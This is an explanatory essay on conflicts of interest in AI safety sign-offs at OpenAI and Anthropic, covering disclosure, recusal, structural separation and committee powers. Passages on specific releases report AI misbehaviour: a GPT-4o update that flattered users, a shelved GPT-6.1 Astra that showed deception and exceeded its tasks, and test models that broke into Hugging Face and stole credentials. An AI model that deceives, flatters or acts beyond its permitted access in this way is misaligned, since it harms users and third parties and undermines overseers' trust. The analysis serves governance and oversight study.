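# Conflicts of interest in internal AI safety sign-off: what disclosure does and what separation adds

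## Who approves an AI release and what makes an approval trustworthy

An AI safety sign-off is a decision by named people that an AI model is safe enough to release or to use inside the company that built it. At the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, the people who decide usually work for the developer and often own shares in it. They therefore have a conflict of interest, which is a personal or organisational stake that could bias a judgment, whether or not it does. The stake can be something other than money, such as power or status, which Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, count among the interests that can conflict with a professional duty.

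Other professions have long faced the same problem. Their most common response is disclosure, which means telling people who rely on a judgment that whoever made it has a conflict of interest, while leaving the conflict in place. Loewenstein and colleagues observe that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy either includes disclosure or consists entirely of it. AI companies could easily adopt disclosure for their sign-offs, but it is less clear that this would make the approvals more trustworthy, and there is some reason to fear it would make them worse.

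### How a lab approves a release

Many AI developers publish policies for handling severe risks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The details differ, but a typical approval works roughly as follows.

The developer's staff first test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and they compare the results with danger thresholds that the company set in advance. If the model crosses a threshold, the company has to add safeguards before release. Staff then write a risk assessment, describing the test results and safeguards and arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal advisory group reads the assessment and makes a recommendation, one or more executives decide whether to release the model,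 and the board of directors oversees the process. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives these last three roles to an advisory group, leaders who can reject the group's advice, and a board committee.

Other companies assign the final decision differently. Cohere's chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist. At Microsoft, executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, rule on a written recommendation. At Naver, a South Korean company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Amazon's policy sends any result above a danger threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the team that developed the model, along with the chief security officer and legal counsel. This is a sensible way to get a problem fixed, but it also places the person responsible for building the model close to the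 judgment about it.

Before an executive signs off on a release, other people have decided how hard to push the model in testing and how to word ambiguous results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can keep its date. A disclosure about the executive alone would not cover these earlier decisions or the pressure on the people making them.

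Regulators have begun to ask how AI developers divide responsibility for risk. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risk, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that the risk management is adequate. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance and use of third parties. But the accountability passages that METR collected from the companies identify decision-makers only by position, and none states what those people own.

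### What the signers stand to gain

Equity is the easiest stake to measure, and at some labs it is now very large. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the holdings of its 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each on average. Holdings vary widely, and at least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings, which leaves more than half of a holding exposed to the share price for longer. OpenAI's staff also have shares, and the company bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees in August 2026, according to 赵, in *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting for the Chinese financial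 outlet Wallstreetcn.

It is hard to know how such sums affect any one approval. If delaying a model reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, the average employee would lose about $440,000 on paper. A disaster traced to the model could cost far more, so shareholders have a reason to want safety as well as speed. But the two incentives are not equally strong, because the gain from shipping comes soon and is fairly certain, while the harm is uncertain, may come much later, and would fall largely on people who own no shares.

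Bonuses can create a sharper conflict than equity if they depend on a launch date or on revenue from a particular product. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also lists the wish to keep high pay among the reasons employees stay silent about breaches of a safety policy. Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the company once had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised it. Saunders points out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of its safety advisory group and then used the equity to keep that person quiet. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo these terms.

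Some stakes are not financial. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team censor their own doubts and explain away warnings. Saunders argues that people who have spent years building a system and making it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about its dangers, even if they have no money at risk. Belief in the company's mission can have a similar effect. A signer who is convinced that the world will be better off if their company leads the field instead of a rival has a reason to approve a doubtful model, and would not think of that reason as self-interest.

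A company can disclose a shareholding in one line and publish the formula for a bonus, but the existing rules cover only a few people. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, found that the pay tables in Anthropic's stock market filing cover two of the seven cofounders, because the company counts only those two as executive officers. The other five hold titles such as chief science officer and chief compute officer. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, though the pledges are not legally binding. Such a pledge weakens the personal motive, but the cofounders still have an interest in the share price because a higher price increases the value of their gift.

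Career hopes, loyalty and belief are much harder to disclose usefully. A signer could write "I believe in this company's mission" on a form, but so could nearly everyone else at the company, and a reader would not know how far to discount the approval.

### Deliberate corruption and unintended bias

To protect a payout, a signer might approve a model they know is unsafe. Penalties and the threat of exposure are the obvious ways to deter this, and a dishonest signer may well lie on the disclosure form too. But most psychological research on conflicts of interest is about people who want to judge fairly and fail.

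Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, argue that self-interest acts on people automatically and often without their awareness, whereas professional duty takes conscious effort. Drawing on the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, they explain that people ask whether they *can* believe a conclusion they want to accept, but whether they *must* believe one they want to resist. Safety tests on AI models leave room for both, because when a model fails at a dangerous task, an evaluator can conclude either that it lacks the ability or that the test was too weak to bring the ability out. Moore and Loewenstein add that lapses tend to start small, in ambiguous cases, and then grow, because changing course would mean admitting that the earlier decisions were wrong.

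Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found experimental evidence of unintended bias in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly resolve. They told half that the firm under audit had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the firm's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%, a modest gap (p = 0.037). The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The gap in approvals appeared even though the cases were hypothetical and no one's income depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be strict, as they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction. Because the problems had no clear right answer, the experiment shows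 that judgments leaned towards the client, but not how often they were wrong.

A second experiment tested whether people could drop the bias when paid to do so. Moore and colleagues had 112 participants act out the sale of a company in groups of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents gave a public valuation, then gave the experimenters a private one and earned an extra $3 if it came close to an expert panel's figure. Their private valuations were biased too, which suggests that they believed their public ones and weren't just playing a part. Three dollars is a small incentive, and a larger one might have worked better. But if the finding carries over to AI companies, a signer could fill in a disclosure form honestly, try hard to be objective, and still lean towards release.

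### Disclosure, recusal and separation

Disclosure is the mildest of three remedies for a conflict of interest. The second, recusal, removes a conflicted person from a particular decision. The strongest, structural separation, arranges pay, appointment, reporting lines or authority so that the person judging does not gain from the answer.

Suppose the executive who signs off a new model owns $50 million of the company's stock. With disclosure, the company reports the $50 million in its published risk assessment, and the executive still signs. With recusal, the executive steps aside and a colleague signs. With structural separation, the decision belongs to someone who is appointed by the board, receives no stock, and cannot be fired by the head of product.

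Recusal works well when only one person has the conflict, such as a signer whose spouse runs the product team, but it does little when everyone has the same conflict. If the average employee holds $44 million in stock, a recused executive's replacement probably has a similar stake. Saunders's minimum standard for high-risk decisions is to involve people without a conflict of interest, and such a company may have to find them outside its own staff.

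Separation can also take place within a company. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a team that checks the company's safety controls and reports directly to the board. The team could examine, among other things, who can override a decision to hold a model back. Internal auditors pose less of a security risk than an outside firm, but their independence is more open to doubt. Close technical reviews can also delay launches in an industry that releases a major model about every 110 days. Even if auditors report to the board, their belief in the company's mission may bias them.

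### Two meanings of "more trustworthy"

An approval process might become more trustworthy because it lets fewer unsafe models through, or because outsiders can better estimate how many it lets through. Disclosure could cause either change without the other.

The first meaning concerns the false approval rate, the share of unsafe models that a sign-off process would approve. In an invented example, AI companies submit 1,000 models for sign-off, 900 of them are safe, and the process approves all 900. The table shows what happens to the 100 unsafe models.

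| False approval rate | Unsafe models approved | All models approved | Share of approved models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 70% | 70 | 970 | 7.2% |

In general, if *u* is the share of submitted models that are unsafe, *f* the false approval rate and *a* the share of safe models that the process approves, then:

Unsafe share of approved models = (*u* × *f*) ÷ (*u* × *f* + (1 − *u*) × *a*)

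If signers with an undisclosed conflict approve 50% of unsafe models, 5.3% of approved models would be unsafe. A remedy that cut the signers' rate to 10% would lower that share to 1.1%. If disclosure instead made signers less restrained and raised their rate to 70%, the share would rise to 7.2%.

The result also depends on what the developers submit. If only 1% of models were unsafe, a process that passed half of the unsafe ones would still end up with only 0.5% unsafe models among those it approved. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of a good sign-off process, since the developers may have built few dangerous models. A stricter process can also block more safe models. In the original example, a process that passed a tenth of unsafe models but rejected a fifth of safe ones would block 180 safe models, and 1.4% of the models it approved would be unsafe.

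Suppose an outsider assumes that the false approval rate is 10% when it is really 50%. She expects 1.1% of approved models to be unsafe, but the true figure is 5.3%. If she learns that the signers own stock, she may raise her estimate and come closer to the truth, but the models are as dangerous as before. She can infer the direction of the bias from the shareholding, but not its strength. As Loewenstein and colleagues point out, people can discount advice properly only if they have some idea of how a conflict changes the adviser's behaviour. Otherwise, they may ignore the disclosure. A record of past approvals and their outcomes, or an independent test of the model, would help her more.

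Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that transparency in general cannot produce well-calibrated trust by itself, because many of the relevant details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. They recommend independent audits instead. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in that recommendation.

Disclosure could even raise the false approval rate to 70% while letting outsiders estimate that rate correctly. A customer who can refuse to buy the model might then be better off, but someone who is harmed by the model without using it would be worse off, no matter how accurate the public's estimate is.

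### What disclosure might be expected to do

Optimists expect disclosure to improve the behaviour of the people who must disclose. If signers know that readers will discount a conflicted approval, they have a reason to remove the conflict. A company that had to print its signers' shareholdings beside every approval might give the decision to someone with no shares. Research on health and safety warnings offers some support for this view. Loewenstein and colleagues report that when public disclosure brings benefits, they come more often from changes in the disclosers' behaviour than from the public's response.

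Others expect disclosure to increase bias. A signer who has disclosed a conflict may feel freer to favour release, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. A signer may also overstate the case for safety to offset readers' expected scepticism, which is called strategic exaggeration. In several laboratory experiments, advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict.

Disclosure may also change little. A signer who is unaware of a bias cannot correct it, and readers may not care. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of patients had little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. At an AI company where almost everyone is a shareholder, disclosing that the signer owns shares would surprise nobody, and the same people would go on signing unless someone without shares could take over the decision.

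## OpenAI: a safety committee with power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release that executives want. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Some of them sit outside the company, and the chair cannot sit on the company's board. This gives some authority over releases to people outside the company that sells the models, which goes well beyond disclosure. OpenAI does much less on disclosure itself. The public knows little about what the people who approve its models own, and part of what it knows came out in a lawsuit.

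### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

Two OpenAI documents describe the process. The *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, is the company's own policy on the most severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who approves a deployment.

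OpenAI follows the usual order of tests, advice, executive decision and board oversight. A low test score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove the model has one, so staff also consider other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. OpenAI calls their finding a "holistic judgment", which leaves room for the wishful reading of evidence that Moore and Loewenstein describe.

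The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, determines whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the company's final decision and can reject the group's recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can require more safeguards or halt the release.

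The advisers and executives all work for the company. Only the committee has a chair with no job or board seat there, so any independence in the process has to come from the committee.

The written rules are out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would update the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* pointed to attacks by some of the company's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to the possibility that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

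OpenAI published an overview of its safeguards in November, but there was no sign of a replacement framework by early December, so the 2025 framework remains the best guide to who decides on releases. It predates the company's restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that has long criticised the restructuring, points out that the framework leaves out the committee's power to stop a deployment.

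OpenAI's 2025 framework set no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because the company had intended to add them before any model got that far. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and rated it Critical for cybersecurity. The company had concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under the framework. It may well have been right, but it was working out what its own rules required while also deciding whether to ship. That gives a signer who wants to ship more freedom than a standard fixed beforehand would.

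### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated, supervise charities. They agreed not to oppose the change in return for a list of commitments.

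The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the Safety and Security Committee a committee of the Foundation and requires the company to sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. On paper this is a broad power, because the committee can act when it thinks OpenAI's rules are too weak, whereas a compliance auditor would have to show that OpenAI had broken one of them.

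On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same rule covers committee members' decisions. Normally, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' interests against the public purpose.

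The agreement also protects the chair's access to information. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information the company's directors regularly receive, along with anything else they get about safety and security.

The committee started under very different terms. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee later that year.

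The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment, sought by the attorneys general, that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not serve on the company's board. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, and the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI in line with human interests.

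Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano would join both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the safety committee. California's version of the commitment calls for "at least one current" Foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, but even *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment written a year after the agreement, counts the requirement as met.

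The Foundation's board has 11 members, so the other nine still sit on both boards. This weakens one of the Foundation's main powers, appointing and removing the company's directors. If the company's board handled safety badly, the nine would have to vote to replace themselves or one another. They must take annual training on their separate duties to the two organisations, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

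Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), though shareholders acting without the Foundation can remove no more than a third of them in any twelve months. They cannot remove Kolter or Christiano this way, since neither is a director of the company, but the other nine have a reason to avoid angering investors.

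### What directors may consider and what they may own

The mission rule limits the reasons directors can act on, but not what they can own. A director with a large stake in one of OpenAI's suppliers can keep it, vote on a release, and comply with the rule by disregarding the stake when voting.

The rule still helps against deliberate favouritism. If emails showed that directors had approved a risky model to meet a revenue target, the attorneys general would have a clear breach to act on. Directors who hold back a profitable model can also tell angry shareholders that they were not allowed to consider profit. The rule does much less about unintended bias. The auditors in the study by Moore and colleagues favoured a hypothetical client, and a director with real money at stake may be more biased while sincerely believing that they are considering only the mission.

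The rule also does not guard against bias that comes from belief in the mission. A director who approved a model of doubtful safety because they believed humanity would benefit from OpenAI staying ahead of its rivals would still comply with the rule.

The Foundation has its own financial stake in OpenAI. At the restructuring it held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and received a warrant for additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed. By December 2026 the Foundation had become the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Most of that wealth is presumably OpenAI stock. If a delayed release took 1% off the stock's value, the Foundation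 could have over a billion dollars less to spend on curing diseases and its other causes. Its directors wouldn't lose the money personally, but like the Anthropic cofounders who pledged their stock to charity, they could still want the price to rise.

Several directors and executives also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* lists the following:

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Outside interest |
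|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | Equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI; a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company in talks to sell OpenAI power |
| Greg Brockman | President | Equity in Cerebras |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Equity in Cerebras |
| Bret Taylor | Chair of both boards | Chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI business partner |

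Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total. His case matters most for sign-off because he or someone he designates makes the company's final decision on a release. D'Angelo, who has a stake in an OpenAI supplier, was one of the safety committee's original members in 2024. If he is still on it, he is helping to decide whether OpenAI's products are safe.

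It is hard to say how strongly these interests would affect a particular release. Cerebras makes AI chips and gains when OpenAI needs more computing power. Delaying one model by a month would probably have little effect on a $20 billion contract, but a broader slowdown, which a safety committee might one day need to impose, could have a much larger one.

Customers' interests are more mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers, significant enough that the company profiles them on its website. A bank might want the newest model early, but it would also suffer if that model leaked data or attacked the bank's systems.

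Critics learned of the dealings with Cerebras, Helion and Sierra from documents in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A good disclosure policy would have revealed them without a lawsuit. The agreement with California requires "robust" conflict of interest policies but does not require OpenAI to publish them, and Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the company had not disclosed the details. A majority of OpenAI's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgment, whereas regulators set such tests for company auditors.

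Little seems to be public about the finances of the committee's two most independent members. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, so he has an interest in the AI safety business but no obvious interest in faster releases from OpenAI. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Neither the Foundation's announcement nor his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) mentions whether he has any equity from that time.

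Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. Because he sits on OpenAI's board, he will recuse himself at the center from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of rivals' models. OpenAI has announced no comparable recusals for directors who have business with the company and vote on its safety.

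Neither the *Frontier Governance Framework* nor the agreement with California requires OpenAI to publish the holdings of the advisers and executives who act before the committee does. A reader who wanted to discount the company's approval of a model because of those holdings would have to guess how large they are.

### Two decisions: GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The company began withdrawing it within days. In an account published that May, OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the launch. But the results of its standard tests looked good, and users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured flattery. The company gave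 more weight to the positive results than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

It did not name the people who made the decision. The severe risks in the Preparedness Framework did not include flattery, so the update may never have reached the safety committee.

OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had released on 3 September 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

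Here too, the public doesn't know who made the decision. Jain gave the reasons for it, but it could have come from the Safety Advisory Group's advice, from Altman, or from Kolter's committee. If executives with a financial interest in the launch cancelled it on their own, the case would show that conflicted people can still decide against a launch. If they wanted to go ahead and the committee stopped them, it would be evidence for separation.

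Nobody outside the company can tell whether commercial pressure explains the 2025 outcome or better governance explains the 2026 one, because the facts fit other explanations just as well. Someone with no shares might have approved the GPT-4o update, since most of the evidence supported it. But users' approval also brings in revenue, and a signer with an interest in growth might have found it more persuasive than a few testers' unease.

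Even a signer who cared only about OpenAI's share price might have shelved GPT-6.1. The company already had a new flagship model on the market, GPT-6 Astra, released less than four weeks earlier. Its models had attacked another company in July, and California's attorney general was investigating. A second incident, caused by a model the company knew to be deceptive, could have been ruinous.

Even if the motives were known, no one could calculate a false approval rate from one bad approval and one refusal. For each model OpenAI considered, an outsider would need to know what the advisers recommended, who decided, what those people owned, and how the model later behaved. The outsider could then check whether people with larger stakes approved more of the models that turned out badly.

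### How far the committee's power reaches

Some evidence suggests that the committee does more than watch. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Many other times, he said, a model was delayed while the committee waited for information or data it had requested before its final review. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. This is encouraging, as Not For Private Gain acknowledges, but the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The absence of pushback might mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

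Not For Private Gain mainly worries that the committee lacks the means to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. If it doesn't, they depend on the company's staff for most of their information. Even an independent committee may approve an unsafe model if it relies on test results from a team with a conflict of interest, and for the same reasons the team did.

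Under the agreement with California, the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore insist on a technical team for the committee, but its board would have to request one, and nine of the board's 11 members are also directors of the company.

The scope of the committee's approval right is also uncertain. OpenAI has not published the contract that grants this right, or the September 2024 document that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

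The Hugging Face attack shows why the scope matters. The models involved were still in testing, so the failure was in decisions about internal use, not about a release. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July AI agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems and stole credentials, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

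The staff who let the tests continue may have misjudged an unfamiliar situation, and nothing public suggests that they were protecting their shares. But they were making safety decisions, and it is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but the power to halt models is most useful before any damage occurs.

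Critics also say that OpenAI has weakened the staff and rules the committee relies on. The company's previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A reorganisation could have innocent reasons, but it shows that the company controls the careers of the people who write the risk assessments.

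The dispute over rules concerns two OpenAI documents, the Preparedness Framework and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI can face penalties under California law if it breaks the newer framework, which Not For Private Gain calls a "watered-down version" of the older one. The Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether safeguards are sufficient, while under the newer framework the group's recommendations only inform the company's written justification for accepting a risk. The older framework also commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, whereas the newer one says it "may" seek their input. OpenAI presents the newer framework as a legal baseline and says it will keep using the older one where its own practices go further. That is a reasonable way to organise two policies, but it makes the stricter promises easier to abandon.

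A formal power can also fail when someone tries to use it. OpenAI's board had clear authority to fire Altman, and it did so in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Halting one model is a much smaller step than firing a chief executive, and the committee's authority now has the backing of two attorneys general. But if the committee blocked a model the company's revenue depended on, it could face the same pressure from employees and investors, with far more money at stake than in 2023.

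In his statement on joining the board, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Not For Private Gain has proposed that OpenAI report when and how the committee has used its power to delay or halt a model, which would make that easier.

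## Anthropic: independent reviewers, executive signers

Anthropic's safety policy sets strict conflict-of-interest rules for the outside reviewers who comment on its safety judgments, including a ban on owning Anthropic shares. It sets none for the two executives who make those judgments, the chief executive and the official who runs the safety policy, and both may own shares.

These rules come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that Anthropic first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December.

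Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others pressed on, the least careful would set the pace. The policy also stopped listing fixed safeguards for each future level of danger. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for the safety of its systems, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard alone. It does commit to publishing its own assessment of the risks and of whether the benefits justify them, which makes it more important who makes that judgment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the extra openness and the honesty about what a single company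 can promise, but found that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting.

### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and the riskier ones it uses internally. The report covers what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic's specialists draft the assessment. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send their decision, the assessment and the internal criticism to the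 board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to have a say over the company without owning any of it.

Directors and trustees receive the criticism along with the decision, so they can see which objections the executives overruled, but normally only after the executives have decided.

The board and the Trust must both approve the report when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other developers' models pose much the same danger anyway. This stronger check is sensible, since a company racing its competitors could use the argument to excuse almost any release. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a "major role", and the executives who approve the report are well placed to understate that role.

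Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on a schedule separate from its model launches. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions. The policy does not require the board, the Trust or an outside reviewer to examine the analysis before the launch.

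### Rules for reviewers and rules for signers

The policy treats the two groups very differently:

| | External reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest in Anthropic | Barred for the organisation, the people doing the review and everyone above them in its reporting chain | No rule |
| Relatives, partners or housemates at Anthropic | Barred for the same people | No rule |
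| Dependence on Anthropic's goodwill | Should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue, reputation and success | No rule; both work for the company |
| Role | Publish an opinion | Make the decision |

The rule about superiors is good because a reviewer with no shares could still feel pressure from a boss who had some. The rule on dependence is looser, since an organisation that got half its income from AI companies would not depend on them "entirely" but might still hesitate to offend them.

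The signers probably hold enormous stakes in Anthropic. In October 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. If he still holds the post, both signers are among the seven cofounders who, according to Gerut, split about $200 billion of stock almost evenly. That comes to nearly $29 billion each, most of which they have pledged to give away. A 1% fall in the share price would cost each of them over $280 million on paper. The pay tables in Anthropic's stock market filing leave out five of the cofounders, and Kaplan's title suggests that he is one of them.

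Ordinary company rules are unlikely to fill the gap. Listed companies in the United States must have a code of conduct that covers conflicts of interest, but these codes mainly protect the company from employees with competing interests, such as a stake in a supplier. They don't usually treat shares in the employer as a conflict, because investors want executives to gain when the company does. In a safety decision, the important conflict is between the company and the public, and owning shares gives the signer a financial reason to favor the company.

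### When outsiders must review a report

The policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out too much for a reader to meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each find that the public version leaves out too much, so the executives can't block that finding on their own. The policy gives the Trust no similar say over whether a model is highly capable.

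Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an external review of any Risk Report, or part of one, and Anthropic must then arrange it. But the review can be private, in which case the public might learn nothing from it.

Even a compulsory external review comes after the executives have approved the report. Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days of receipt. The directors and trustees may therefore have had the report for five weeks before they can read an independent opinion of it. Anthropic says it will try to finish external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

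Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether Anthropic was right to withhold what it did. They are not allowed to reveal confidential information, such as a model's design or cost. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after the February rewrite:

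| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes to review and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Introduced Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research and the use of internal criticism; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers; guaranteed it regular briefings |
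| 3.3 | 26 May | Refined when Anthropic must analyse a single model between reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the automated-research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions; let several reviewers divide a report; cut the guaranteed readership of the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees |

Version 3.2 did the most for reviewer independence. Before it, Anthropic could choose its reviewers without the Trust's consent, so it could pick sympathetic ones. Under version 3.4, the public learns more about redactions, but fewer employees are guaranteed to see the redacted material. Anthropic attributed this narrower access to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth.

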